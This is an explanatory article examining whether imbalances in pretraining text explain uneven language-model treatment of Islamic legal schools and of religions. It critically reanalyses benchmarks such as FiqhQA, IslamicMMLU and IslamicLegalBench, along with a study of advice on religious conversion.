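# Pretraining-data imbalance and the uneven treatment of religious traditions and schools by language models

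## Religious schools, training text and four kinds of uneven treatment

Pretraining-data imbalance is a difference in how much text a language model's training corpus contains about, or from within, comparable traditions. A language model writes an answer by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and picking one. The probabilities come from the corpus, a very large body of text taken mostly from the web, which has more text on some religions, denominations and schools of religious law than on others. Researchers have found that models state one school's law more accurately than another's, give one school's ruling when the question doesn't name a school, and describe joining some faiths more warmly than joining others. Many of these researchers attribute the uneven answers to the uneven text.

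### How a model is built, and where religion comes in

Most developers keep their corpora secret, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and code for every stage of developing a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

Before the main training run, the Olmo team removed duplicates from its crawled web pages, then used automatic classifiers to sort the rest into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 tiers of quality. The team trained many tiny models on different topic mixtures and chose the mixture predicted to score best on a set of test tasks. That mixture gave science, mathematics and software far more weight than they have on the raw web. The team also used the quality tiers to set how often each page appears. In one example it gives, it drops the worst 40% of pages and includes the best 5% seven times.

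None of this is about religion, but it affects religious text. The team set proportions between topics, not between traditions within a topic, so the ratio of Hanafi to Maliki text (two of the Islamic schools described below) depends on what the crawl and the quality filter leave. The team took the quality classifier's examples of good text largely from chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, so a website of short questions and answers on Islamic law might well outrank a digitised classical manual, though this is a guess. The team also kept only the English documents from its large collection of academic PDFs.

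Pretraining comes next and is by far the largest stage, at up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. It adjusts the model's internal numbers to make each next token in the corpus a little more probable. It adds up the errors over all tokens, so a tradition with ten times the text contributes ten times as many terms. A much shorter stage follows, on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and machine-written questions and answers.

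A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers post-train it. They have it imitate example answers, then train it on pairs of better and worse answers, then reward answers that pass some check. Religious content can enter through the examples, the way people or models rank the answers, and policies on sensitive subjects. Developers seem to have little explicit policy on religion. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) found almost no mention of religion in the public documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic set out how their models should behave. If post-training changes answers about religion, it may do so mostly by teaching general habits such as caution and neutrality.

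The remaining factor is the prompt, which includes the user's question and any standing instructions from the company running the service. The answer depends partly on the language of the question and whether it names a school. Some services also search a library first and add the passages they find to the prompt, a method called retrieval. A retrieved passage can supply a ruling that the model never learned in training.

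### What a school of law is, and why schools disagree

A school of Islamic law, or madhhab, is a tradition of interpretation. *Islamic Law Lexicon :: Madhhab* (Daniel, 2017) describes the schools as groups of scholars who each decide cases by collectively agreed rules. The four Sunni schools (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali) are named after jurists who died between 767 and 855. According to the encyclopedia entry *Madhhab* (Kamali, 1987), the Hanafi school was the largest, with about a third of the world's Muslims, and predominated in Turkey, Pakistan and Afghanistan. The Maliki school prevailed in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, the Shafi'i in Indonesia, Malaysia and East Africa, and the Hanbali in Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The Shia have their own schools, the largest of which is the Twelver (Ja'fari).

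All the Sunni schools work from the Qur'an and hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. They disagree about which reports to accept, how broadly to apply a general phrase, and what other kinds of reasoning count. Kamali gives the example of a man who pays his brother's debt without being asked. Maliki and Hanbali jurists say he can claim the money back, citing a verse about repaying good with good. Hanafi and Shafi'i jurists find the verse too general to settle the matter.

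The funeral prayer for an absent person is a cleaner example. It appears in FiqhQA, a test for language models introduced in *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) and based on an encyclopedia of fiqh, or Islamic jurisprudence. The question is whether Muslims may hold the funeral prayer without the body when someone dies far away. Jurists on both sides agree that the Prophet prayed for the Negus, the ruler of Abyssinia, who had died in his own country. Hanafi and Maliki jurists hold that this was a privilege of the Prophet alone, so the prayer is not prescribed for anyone else. Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists hold that it is prescribed, because the reports are authentic and anyone who claims a special privilege has to show evidence for it.

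This summary simplifies the law. In *Funeral Prayer in Absentia*, a Shafi'i answer on IslamQA.org, Rasheed allows only people outside the town where the person died to perform the prayer. For the Hanbali school, islamqa.info, a separate site, mentions a second view narrated from Ahmad ibn Hanbal himself. Schools do rank their internal opinions. Daniel explains that one view, the *mashhur*, counts as predominant, and that a jurist must justify departing from it. "The Maliki position" therefore usually means the predominant one, and a model may lose marks for giving a minority view from the right school.

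Sunni jurists do not regard the other schools' rulings as ordinary mistakes. Kamali writes that the four Sunni schools accepted one another as equally orthodox by consensus, and that a Muslim can move between them without formalities. The Amman Message, a Jordanian declaration, recognises the followers of eight schools, including Shia ones, as Muslims, but this does not make every ruling equally sound. A careful answer identifies the school whose law it gives. For example, a fatwa (a jurist's advisory opinion) on the Jordanian site aliftaa.jo permits the absent funeral prayer, attributes that view to Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists, and adds that Hanafi and Maliki scholars do not allow it.

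Christian denominations divide in a similar way over baptism. Catholic, Orthodox and Lutheran churches baptise infants, while Baptists baptise only people who can profess the faith themselves, and both sides argue from the New Testament. Many Baptists, however, do not regard infant baptism as baptism at all, so the mutual recognition found among Sunni schools should not be assumed elsewhere.

### Four kinds of uneven treatment

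Studies of religion in language models measure quite different things, often under the single word "bias". It helps to keep four of them apart.

| Kind | Meaning | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | A difference in how often a model states a named tradition's position correctly | "What is the Maliki ruling on the funeral prayer for an absent person?" |
| Default choice | The tradition whose position a model gives when the question names none | "My uncle died abroad. Can we hold the funeral prayer for him here?" |
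| Attitude gap | A difference in how favourably a model speaks of traditions, or of joining and leaving them | "I was raised Catholic and Buddhism attracts me. What do you think?" |
| Omission | Leaving a tradition, or religion altogether, out of an answer where it would be relevant | "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" |

An accuracy gap is the easiest kind of uneven treatment to measure because there is an answer key. Atif and colleagues made the training-data explanation concrete when they found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, got Hanafi rulings right more often than Maliki ones in English.

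*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tests which Sunni school a model favours by default. It uses 800 multiple-choice questions in which each of the four options is the correct ruling of a different school, so no answer is wrong. A model without a preference should pick each school about a quarter of the time. The format requires four different rulings, so it would not work for the funeral prayer, on which the schools give only two. Equal shares are a convenient baseline but not necessarily ideal. The shares could instead match each school's number of followers, or the model could explain the disagreement, which a test requiring a single letter does not allow. A model that favours one school may still have information about the others. When Holm, in *Ethical AI in Islamic Studies*, asked four AI tools whether a Hanafi ruling automatically applies to Muslims worldwide,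 all four correctly answered no.

Attitude gaps can't be checked against correct answers either, so researchers look for asymmetry. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user describe a lifelong faith and a pull towards another, then swapped the two faiths and asked again. A model judge (a language model that grades other models' answers) scored each reply from 1, strongly discouraging, to 7, strongly encouraging. If J is a religion's average score when users consider joining it and L is its average when they consider leaving, J − L is positive for a religion that the model favours. The team declines to call such a difference bias. Some religions do not seek converts, and some are much more demanding to live in, so an honest adviser might also treat them unevenly.

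Every answer leaves out nearly everything, so judging omission requires an outside standard. Wingate and colleagues, whose benchmark supplied the marriage question in the table, asked American adults whether they would expect answers to such questions to mention religion. The models faced a low bar, since an answer passed if it named a faith, suggested prayer or referred the user to an imam or a bishop. An answer can also leave out one tradition while covering its neighbours, for instance by giving the four Sunni positions on the funeral prayer but not the Twelver one. The fiqh tests in *Sacred or Synthetic?* and *IslamicMMLU* cover only the Sunni schools, so they cannot detect an omission of the Twelver position.

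Each kind of uneven treatment affects different people. Abdelaal and colleagues describe a Maliki user who receives Hanbali-leaning answers and may adopt rulings that the user's own tradition does not endorse. A Moroccan family that asks about an uncle who died in Canada, and is told only that the prayer is prescribed, is in that position. The ruling is respectable law and they are free to follow it, so the harm is mainly that they don't know they have made a choice. A scholar could tell them, but people who turned to a chatbot because they had no scholar to ask probably won't find out. Attitude gaps affect people who are thinking of changing religion, and omission affects believers who would have wanted to hear about prayer or a priest. *FaithfulBench* (2026) examines a related concern, whether AI counsel upholds or undermines the faith that a user professes.

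### Why the four need not share a cause

Accuracy and default choice come apart even on paper. Suppose a user asks for a ruling and names no school. The probability of a given ruling is then a sum over the schools:

P(ruling | question) = Σ P(school | question) × P(ruling | question, school)

An accuracy gap comes from errors in the last factor, what the model has learned about each school's law. A default choice comes mostly from P(school | question), the weight each school gets when nobody has named one. A model could describe the law of all four schools correctly and still default heavily to one of them.

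As an invented example, suppose a model has learned every school's ruling on the funeral prayer correctly and weights the schools 60% Hanafi, 10% Maliki, 20% Shafi'i and 10% Hanbali. "Not prescribed", the Hanafi and Maliki ruling, then has a probability of 70%, and "prescribed", the Shafi'i and Hanbali ruling, has 30%. If the model is set to give its most probable answer, it will give "not prescribed" every time. A moderate imbalance in the text can therefore become a total one in the answers, even without any gaps in the model's knowledge.

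A model's attitude toward a group depends even less on the quantity of text about it. A small group that attracts mostly hostile coverage could have plenty of text in the corpus and get cold answers because of that coverage. Israelsen and colleagues doubt that pretraining data alone explains what they measured, because different models favour different religions, and they suspect that post-training contributes. But companies' corpora also differ, which weakens the inference. To explain omission, Wingate and colleagues suggest that safety policies and default response patterns favour secular or therapeutic advice. If so, doubling the religious text in a corpus might change very little. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) traces religious bias to asmmetries in both "data and fine-tuning", which is plausible, but it does not say how much each contributes.

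### The causal claim, link by link

The data explanation has three steps, each of which needs its own evidence. The corpus contains more text on tradition A than on tradition B. The model therefore learns A better or treats A as the norm. As a result, its answers about the two traditions differ.

Showing that the corpus holds more of A requires counting the text the model actually trained on, after filtering and repetition. The number of a school's followers or the size of a well-known website can't replace that count. Atif and colleagues say they "speculate" when they attribute GPT-4o's Hanafi lead to the amount of Hanafi material on sites such as IslamQA.org. They did not count a corpus, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training corpus.

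The strongest evidence that the extra text causes the better learning comes from training two models that are identical except for the share of text on each tradition, then comparing them. Comparing finished commercial models gives much weaker evidence, because they also differ in size, language mix and post-training. The amount of text is also correlated with other differences between traditions. The tradition with more text may have clearer text, more text in English, or rulings that are easier to state.

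The learned difference must also produce the answers that users see. Testing the same model before and after post-training, with retrieval switched off, would show whether the gap existed before post-training. With an open-corpus model, whose training text anyone can search, researchers can also try to trace an answer to particular documents. Holm's small test left this step out. Three general chatbots scored 2, 4 and 6 points over three questions on Islamic law, and Usul.ai, which retrieves passages from libraries of Islamic texts, scored 8. Holm attributes much of the difference to selection bias in the training data. But Usul.ai could retrieve relevant texts while answering, so its lead is weak evidence of what any of the models learned in pretraining.

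If the data explanation is right, the gap in treatment should widen as the imbalance in the corpus grows and narrow when developers correct the imbalance. A gap that appears only after post-training, or one between two schools with equal amounts of comparable text, would count against the explanation.

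## Tests of models on the schools of Islamic law

The idea that language models know Hanafi law best comes largely from FiqhQA, the test that contains the funeral-prayer question. Atif and colleagues took rulings on worship, marriage and divorce from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, which sets out the positions of the four Sunni schools side by side. They turned the rulings into 120 questions with a reference answer for each school, all in both Arabic and English. Six models were asked to answer each question according to a named school. A language model scored each answer 3 if it was fully correct, 2 if partly correct or incomplete, and 1 if wrong.

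GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash are the large commercial models in the test. Fanar and Allam are small models built for Arabic and English, and Aya Expanse and Gemma 2 are small multilingual ones. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers, first in English and then in Arabic.

| Model | Hanafi | Hanbali | Shafi'i | Maliki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56 / 30 | 49 / 28 | 41 / 29 | 37 / 26 |
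| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 / 31 | 42 / 26 | 36 / 28 | 34 / 17 |
| Fanar | 35 / 31 | 35 / 29 | 42 / 28 | 35 / 23 |
| Gemma 2 | 28 / 6 | 24 / 8 | 24 / 2 | 18 / 7 |
| Allam | 27 / 11 | 26 / 7 | 21 / 11 | 22 / 7 |
| Aya Expanse | 15 / 6 | 21 / 7 | 14 / 5 | 11 / 10 |

GPT-4o scores highest on Hanafi questions in English, but its four scores are nearly level in Arabic. In Atif and colleagues' results, Gemini also scores higher in English on Hanafi questions (50%) than on Maliki ones (34%), although they write that it does not share GPT-4o's disparity. Gemini's gap in Arabic is 14 points, compared with 4 for GPT-4o. They also describe Fanar as even. Its shares of fully correct English answers are similar across the schools, but its shares of completely wrong ones range from 19% on Shafi'i questions to 33% on Maliki ones.

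Atif and colleagues extend their speculation about Hanafi web text to Fanar, whose pretraining they think was more balanced. They infer this balance from Fanar's balanced scores, so the scores can't also be evidence for the explanation. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), a later test covering seven schools, cites GPT-4o's Hanafi lead as "likely reflecting training data bias" towards sites such as IslamQA.org. This is a stronger claim than Atif and colleagues' speculation, but neither group counted any text. The later paper's bibliography also credits IslamQA.org to Muhammad Salih al-Munajjid, who supervises a different site, islamqa.info.

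### Could the gap be chance?

Each percentage comes from only 120 questions. If p₁ and p₂ are two shares, each from n separate questions, the standard error of the difference between them is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With values of 0.56 and 0.37 and n = 120, the standard error of the gap is about 6 points. The 19-point gap is three times that, with a 95% interval from roughly 7 to 31 points. So the gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

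Calling the gap between Hanafi and Maliki law "probably real" assumes that someone chose that comparison before seeing the results. Four schools make six pairs, so six models in two languages give 72 possible comparisons. The largest of 72 gaps will look impressive even if each model is equally accurate on every school. But Gemini scored about two and a half standard errors higher on Hanafi than on Maliki law in both languages, which would be an unlikely coincidence. The Hanafi lead also remains under more lenient marking. In English, GPT-4o was completely wrong on 10% of the Hanafi questions and 23% of the Maliki ones.

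The formula treats the Hanafi and Maliki results as if they came from separate questions, when both come from the same 120. A paired test would make better use of them. GPT-4o was fully right on about 67 questions for the Hanafi school and about 44 for the Maliki school. A question that it got right for both schools, or for neither, gives no information about which school it knows better. Let b be the number it got right only for the Hanafi school and c the number it got right only for the Maliki school. McNemar's test, the standard one for such pairs, uses the ratio

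(b − c) / √(b + c)

The numerator is 23 however many questions GPT-4o got right for both schools. If the two sets of results were unrelated, this overlap would be about 25 questions, so b = 42, c = 19 and the ratio is 2.9. But an obscure question is probably hard whichever school it names, so the overlap is probably larger. If it was 35, then b = 32, c = 9 and the ratio is 3.6, which is considerably stronger evidence of a difference between the schools, even though the percentages are the same.

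Pairing would also show where the gap comes from. The funeral-prayer entry is labelled "Disagreement", so the set presumably includes some questions on which the schools agree. A model that states the common ruling on those questions should be right for all four schools. If the Hanafi lead appeared there too, the likely cause would be the wording of the reference answers or the marking. A lead confined to disputed questions would be much stronger evidence that the model has learned Hanafi law better than that of the other schools.

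### Could the test favour Hanafi answers?

Atif and colleagues say that they knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several reference answers where they noticed inconsistencies or omissions. They could spot faulty Hanafi answers more easily than faulty Maliki ones, so the Maliki reference answers may contain more mistakes, and a model loses marks whenever it contradicts a mistaken answer.

Errors in the Maliki answer key can hardly explain the whole gap, though. If GPT-4o knew both schools equally well, the Hanafi key were perfect, and every faulty entry cost the model a fully correct mark, about a third of the Maliki entries (some 40 of 120) would have to be faulty to lower the score from 56% to 37%. "Several" corrections suggests an error rate closer to one in twenty, which would account for about 3 points.

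The Arabic results are also hard to explain by errors in the Maliki answer key. The English and Arabic versions contain the same rulings, so a faulty ruling should lower a model's score in both languages, but GPT-4o's gap shrinks from 19 points in English to 4 in Arabic. A shortage of English text on Maliki law would explain that pattern better. The comparison is weaker than it looks, however, because the change is less than two standard errors and Gemini keeps most of its gap in Arabic.

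GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers from the extracted rulings, translated them into English, took the test, and graded all the models' answers. People reviewed the questions and translations. GPT-4o might well give higher grades to answers phrased like its own, which would raise its score relative to the other models. It's less clear why this would raise scores for Hanafi answers in particular, and Gemini, which wrote none of the material, shows a similar Hanafi lead.

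To check GPT-4o's marking, two people for each language also graded a tenth of the answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.77 between GPT-4o and the human markers in English and 0.68 in Arabic. It was only slightly higher between the human markers, at 0.82 and 0.69. Overall agreement was decent, but the sample had just 12 questions per school in each language, so changing one mark would move a school's score by 8 points. That was too few questions to show whether GPT-4o marks one school more generously than another. The less reliable marking in Arabic may also have made real differences between the schools harder to detect in that language.

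Differences in legal vocabulary complicate the marking. Hanafi jurists use *fard* for the highest grade of duty and *wajib* for the grade below it, while the other schools generally treat the two words as equivalent. Atif and colleagues acknowledge that their marking instructions do not account for this. Their judge received the reference answer and the model's answer, but no separate note of which school was in question. If it always distinguished the two words, it would wrongly mark down correct Maliki answers, and if it never did, it would wrongly pass Hanafi answers that confused the two grades. Either mistake would raise the Hanafi scores relative to the Maliki ones. The problem can affect only questions about degrees of obligation, and nobody has reported how many marks it changed.

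An answer that adds relevant information beyond the question may also get 2 points instead of 3, though Atif and colleagues concede that one could argue for full marks. This may contribute to the models' apparent weakness in Arabic. GPT-4o's share of fully correct answers falls from 46% in English to 28% in Arabic, but its share of completely wrong answers rises only from 17% to 19%. Most of the drop is a shift from fully to partly correct answers, which could reflect missing detail, extra detail, or a stricter reading by the judge.

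Finally, an accuracy gap can arise because a model defaults to one school. A model could have learned every school's law but usually give the Hanafi ruling, largely regardless of the school named in the question. It would score very well on Hanafi questions and on any question where another school happens to agree. Its answer on the funeral prayer would be right for the Maliki school, which agrees with the Hanafi ruling, and wrong for the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools. On FiqhQA, this would look like better knowledge of Hanafi law. Anyone rerunning the test could distinguish a default from missing knowledge by checking whether wrong Maliki answers match the Hanafi reference answers. If they usually do, the model may have learned the Maliki rulings but failed to select them.

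Atif and colleagues also told the three best models to reply "I don't know" if they had any doubt, and threatened them with jail. In Arabic, Gemini declined to answer 90% of the questions. In English, GPT-4o answered every question and got about 45% of them wrong, and it declined some only when given a sterner version of the prompt. The researchers did not use this experiment to test the data explanation, but it could bear on it. If scarce text makes a model less certain about Maliki law, and the model can detect that uncertainty, it should decline Maliki questions more often than Hanafi ones. The published results don't break the refusals down by school, and 12 questions per school in each language would be too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

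### A larger test with a different ranking

IslamicMMLU is a good check on FiqhQA because it covers the same four schools and tests many more models. All its questions are multiple-choice and in Arabic. Besides the 800 questions on default choice, its fiqh part has 3,200 questions with one correct answer each. Magdy (2026), in *IslamicMMLU Leaderboard*, credits the work to students at the University of Edinburgh and describes a ranking of 26 models that anyone can add to.

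Several language models extracted rulings from al-Jaziri's encyclopedia of the four schools, and GPT-5.1 drafted the benchmark's questions from these. A specialist in comparative fiqh approved 207 of 213 sampled questions. Scores on the questions with one correct answer ranged from 45% for GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o scored 78.5%, whereas 28% of its Arabic answers in FiqhQA were fully correct. Choosing a ruling from four options is much easier than writing it out, and guessing would score 25%.

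The results by school do not show higher accuracy on Hanafi law. If the table's columns follow the order given in its caption, the 13 models in the lower half of the ranking averaged 64% on Hanafi questions, 66% on Maliki, 67% on Shafi'i and 70% on Hanbali. Nine of the 13 scored lowest on Hanafi questions, and none scored highest on them. GPT-4, the predecessor of GPT-4o, got 64% on Hanafi questions and 69% on Maliki ones.

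The averages don't show whether these models were trained on more Hanbali law. FiqhQA uses the same questions for every school, whereas IslamicMMLU uses different questions for each. If the Hanbali questions are easier, or their wrong options are easier to rule out, nearly every model will do better on them whatever its training data contained. The pattern appears in models from many companies, so it could also reflect web text they have in common.

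The breakdown also seems to rest on only 795 questions, about a quarter of the 3,200 reported. The percentages for each school fit fractions of about 180 to 200 questions, and pooling them with about 35 comparative questions reproduces the overall fiqh scores to the first decimal place. With so few questions, the standard error of a difference between two schools is nearly 5 points for a single model, so most of the individual gaps could be due to chance.

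Still, the disagreement with FiqhQA matters because both tests cover Sunni law and draw on encyclopedias of the four schools. If abundant Hanafi text gave models a strong general advantage in Hanafi law, at least some of that advantage should appear in both question formats. The advantage may exist only in English, which IslamicMMLU doesn't test. That would be compatible with GPT-4o's Arabic results in FiqhQA, but it is a much narrower claim than saying that models know Hanafi law best.

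### Which school models choose by default

The 800 default-choice questions omit the names of the schools. Gemini 3 Flash picked the four schools almost equally often. GPT-5.1 picked the Hanbali option 35.6% of the time, and the models built for Arabic picked the Hanafi option 32–33% of the time. The preferences therefore vary by model, with no general lean towards Hanafi law.

The reported significance tests don't fit these figures. The chi-squared statistic measures how far a set of counts is from an expected set:

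χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

A model without a preference should pick each school about 200 times in 800 answers. GPT-5.1 would have picked the Hanbali option about 285 times, which adds 36 to χ². Its other answers would add at least 12, even if they were split evenly, so χ² would be at least 48. After a correction for testing 26 models, a result is significant if χ² exceeds about 14.9. GPT-5.1's result should therefore be clearly significant. The Arabic models' results should be significant too, since a 32% share of 800 answers gives a χ² of at least 21. However, the team reports a significant result only for Claude Opus 4.5, with a χ² of 16.06.

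A smaller number of answers would resolve the contradiction, because χ² grows in proportion to the number of answers when the percentages are fixed. If the team scored a quarter of these questions, as it seems to have done with the others, GPT-5.1's minimum χ² falls to about 12. That is significant for one model tested alone but not after the correction, which matches what the team reports. With that few answers, a 32% share could easily be chance. This reconstruction from the published percentages may be wrong, but as they stand the figures support at most one or two clear preferences among 26 models.

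The design of the questions can also skew the results. One example asks whether a previously married woman can marry without a guardian. The Hanafi option is that the marriage is valid and the guardian may only object. The Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali options all make it invalid or void, in slightly different words. A model that has no preference among the schools, and is equally likely to answer "valid" or "invalid", would pick the Hanafi option half the time and each of the others about a sixth of the time. Equal shares of 25% are therefore the wrong baseline for indifference on such a question. A model that tends to choose stricter rulings, or longer and more precise options, could also appear to favour whichever school tends to supply them.

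The team shuffled the order of the options, which corrects for a preference for a particular letter but not for any of these effects. A better design would first group options with the same practical result. It could then check whether each model's choices change when the wording changes but the rulings stay the same.

The team suggests that the Arabic models' apparent Hanafi preference arises because Hanafi law predominates in training data from the Gulf. This gets the geography wrong, since Allam comes from Saudi Arabia and Fanar from Qatar, both Hanbali countries in Kamali's account. If the models had picked up local practice from local text, we would expect them to prefer the Hanbali school. Hanafi text could still be plentiful in their corpora for another reason, such as the school's large classical literature, but confirming this would require counting the texts.

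Fanar's results also show that a model can default to a school without being most accurate on it. Fanar was among the models that leaned Hanafi by default, yet it answered 67.5% of the Hanafi questions correctly, against 76–79% for the other three schools. If extra text increased both a model's preference for a school and its accuracy on that school, Fanar should have done better on the Hanafi questions. The small samples and unequal questions make this comparison uncertain, but if an abundance of Hanafi text explains Fanar's default, it is unclear why that text did so little for its accuracy.

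### When a test covers only one school

In *LLMs and Islamic Fiqh*, Alharbi, Almarwani and Aloufi tested models only on the Maliki school, the one on which GPT-4o did worst in FiqhQA. They gave GPT-4o and Allam 550 true-or-false and multiple-choice questions on purification, marriage and trade. They tried four prompts: one without instructions, one that cast the model as a general expert in fiqh, one that told it to follow Maliki principles, and a strict one that told it to rely only on authoritative Maliki sources.

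GPT-4o outscored Allam throughout. Both models did worst on purification, the rules about washing and ritual cleanliness, which Alharbi and colleagues attributed to the complexity of the topic and "limited training exposure". They did not measure exposure, and a shortage of training text on purification would be surprising, because manuals of fiqh traditionally open with it. The models may have done worse because the topic involves more fine distinctions. Without the same questions about another school, the low scores don't show that the models are worse at Maliki law than at Hanafi law.

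GPT-4o did better when told to answer as a Maliki expert, although the instruction contained no Maliki rulings, so the model must already have had some of the knowledge. If the plain questions did not name a school, the model may have given another school's ruling and been marked wrong. Part of the apparent gap in knowledge would then be a default to another school, which a few words in the prompt can change. But *LLMs and Islamic Fiqh* stresses in its abstract that the models were sensitive to phrasing, so the improvement might partly reflect the style of the prompt.

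### Seven schools and one overall score

*IslamicLegalBench* covers more than the four Sunni schools. Elmahjub and colleagues drew 718 questions in English from 38 legal texts, including works from the Twelver and Zaydi schools of Shia law and from the Zahiri school, a literalist tradition that they wrongly count as Shia in one table. An Islamic law scholar read the books and extracted the material by hand. The questions range from naming a book's author to listing the conditions of a contract and explaining the reason behind a rule. The law covered is also harder than in FiqhQA, with much more about sales, debts and property than about prayer.

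With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 scored highest of the nine models tested, at 67.65%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.63%, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, scored lowest at 30.96%. OpenAI's o3 graded the answers, and its grades closely matched those of two human specialists on a sample of 140 answers.

Elmahjub and colleagues publish scores by type of task and not by school, so their results show that GPT-5 is bad at listing conditions but not whether it is worse at Twelver law than at Hanafi law. FiqhQA and IslamicMMLU leave out Shia law altogether, and Magdy has asked for help in adding it. These tests therefore provide no figures comparing accuracy on Sunni and Shia law, where one might expect the largest imbalance among Islamic schools. Splitting the existing *IslamicLegalBench* answers by school would be a start, though only seven of its 38 books are Shia.

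The overall scores also call for caution because each is an average that weights 13 types of task equally, however many questions each type contains. One type has 267 questions and another, on comparing schools, has five. A single question on comparing schools is therefore worth 1.5 points of the overall score, about fifty times as much as a question from the larger type.

Elmahjub and colleagues tested each of nine models twice, once with instructions alone (zero-shot) and once with a few worked examples (few-shot). They report that only two models gained more than one point from the examples. They conclude that the models lack Islamic legal knowledge because their pretraining data contained too little of it, and that better prompts cannot make up for the missing text.

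Their published scores in fact show four models gaining more than a point: GPT-5, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5's gain of 2.2 points depends entirely on two extra correct answers on the five questions comparing schools. If every question counts equally, seven of the nine models gain more than a point, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B goes from losing 3.6 points to gaining 8.9.

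Nearly all of these gains come from the 267 yes-or-no questions about whether a named book discusses a named topic. With examples, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 79% to 98% on these questions, though it could name a book's author only about a fifth of the time. It is unlikely to have learned the books' contents from a few examples. Probably the correct answer is nearly always yes, and the examples made the model answer yes more often. Outside this task, the examples helped some models slightly and hurt others, so the claim that they bring little real benefit holds up reasonably well.

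The conclusion about pretraining doesn't follow, because the result is compatible with scarce text but also with many other explanations. A worked example can show the format of an answer, the expected level of detail or the kind of reasoning required, but it can't supply the six conditions of some other contract. Examples will therefore fail to help whenever a model can't produce a fact. The fact may have been missing from the corpus or too rare for the model to learn, or the model may have learned it in Arabic and failed to retrieve it in English. Post-training could also have made it harder to retrieve. Examples also won't help if a model already understands the format and knows the answer.

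The choice of books weakens the argument further. Elmahjub and colleagues favoured texts that people rarely discuss online or that are hard to find in machine-readable form, to test reasoning and avoid rewarding memorised passages. This was sensible, but poor recall of texts chosen for their scarcity doesn't show how much Islamic law the corpora contain in general. It is also weak evidence of imbalance between schools, since a model could have too little text on all seven.

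The kinds of questions that models fail give better support for their view. GPT-5 correctly answered 78% of the questions on the reason behind a ruling but only 47% of those that ask for a list of conditions, even though the specialists had rated the second kind as easier. A model can often work out a plausible reason from general principles that appear in many texts, but an exact list may appear in only a few books. One would expect this gap if the training data contained plenty of general discussion of Islamic law but not much of the detailed manuals.

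The paper's showcase example, however, shows how much a model's score depends on the answer key. Elmahjub and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Abu Hanifa's conditions for a *salam* contract, in which a buyer pays now for goods to be delivered later, as given in a famous Hanafi manual by al-Quduri. They compared the answer with a reference list of six conditions and marked two of Claude's items, the place of delivery and the availability of the goods, as fabrications. But the standard text of the manual gives seven conditions, and the seventh is the place of delivery, for goods that are costly to transport. The same chapter requires the goods to be available from the contract until the delivery date. Claude's answer was incomplete in other respects, but these two items look like real Hanafi law that the reference omitted.

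## Comparisons across religions and denominations

Tests that compare whole religions rarely have an answer key like the ones that encyclopedias of fiqh supply, so they mostly measure differences in attitude, omissions and default choices. They are still relevant to whether pretraining data explains uneven treatment, because if more text made a model favour a tradition, models should favour the large and much-discussed religions.

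### Advice on changing religion

The broadest comparison is the conversion study by Israelsen and colleagues at Brigham Young University and the B. H. Roberts Foundation. It covers 14 groups: Catholics, evangelical and mainline Protestants, Latter-day Saints, Jehovah's Witnesses, Sunni and Shia Muslims, Jews, Hindus, Buddhists, Sikhs, Bahá'ís, atheists and agnostics. Twenty models advised a simulated user on each of the 182 possible moves from one group to another, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored the 3,640 replies from 1 (discouraging) to 7 (encouraging).

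Two replies from xAI's Grok 4.20 show how the scores work. Grok told a lifelong Catholic drawn to Buddhism that nobody needs to abandon Catholicism to meditate, and warned against "spiritual tourism". The judge gave this reply a 2. It gave a 7 to Grok's reply to a lifelong Buddhist drawn to Catholicism, which called it brave to listen to such a shift and suggested that the attraction might be what Christians call grace.

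The 7 counts towards Catholicism's joining score J and Buddhism's leaving score L, and the 2 counts towards Catholicism's L and Buddhism's J. If these were the only two replies, J − L would be +5 for Catholicism and −5 for Buddhism. In the full study, each score is the average of 13 replies, so this pair adds about 0.4 to Grok's J − L for Catholicism.

Because every reply counts once as joining and once as leaving, a model's J − L scores always add up to zero across the 14 groups. Suppose a model gives 1 to joining the Jehovah's Witnesses, 7 to leaving them, and a neutral 4 to every other move. The Witnesses score −6, and each of the other 13 groups scores about +0.5, even though the model rates all moves among those 13 as neutral. A small positive score may therefore mean only that the model discourages membership in a different group.

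### Which groups the models favoured

On average, the models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith (a small religion founded in nineteenth-century Iran) and Sikhism, and they favoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics least. All twenty models favoured Catholicism. The main text reports that "nearly all" models disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, while an appendix reports that all twenty did.

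Atheism and the Witnesses scored low for different reasons. Models tended to encourage people both to become atheists and to stop being atheists. The Witnesses stood out mainly because models were much less likely to encourage people to join them. Compared with Catholicism, the odds that a model encouraged leaving were 103% higher for atheism and 58% higher for the Witnesses, and the odds that it encouraged joining were 17% lower for atheism and 67% lower for the Witnesses.

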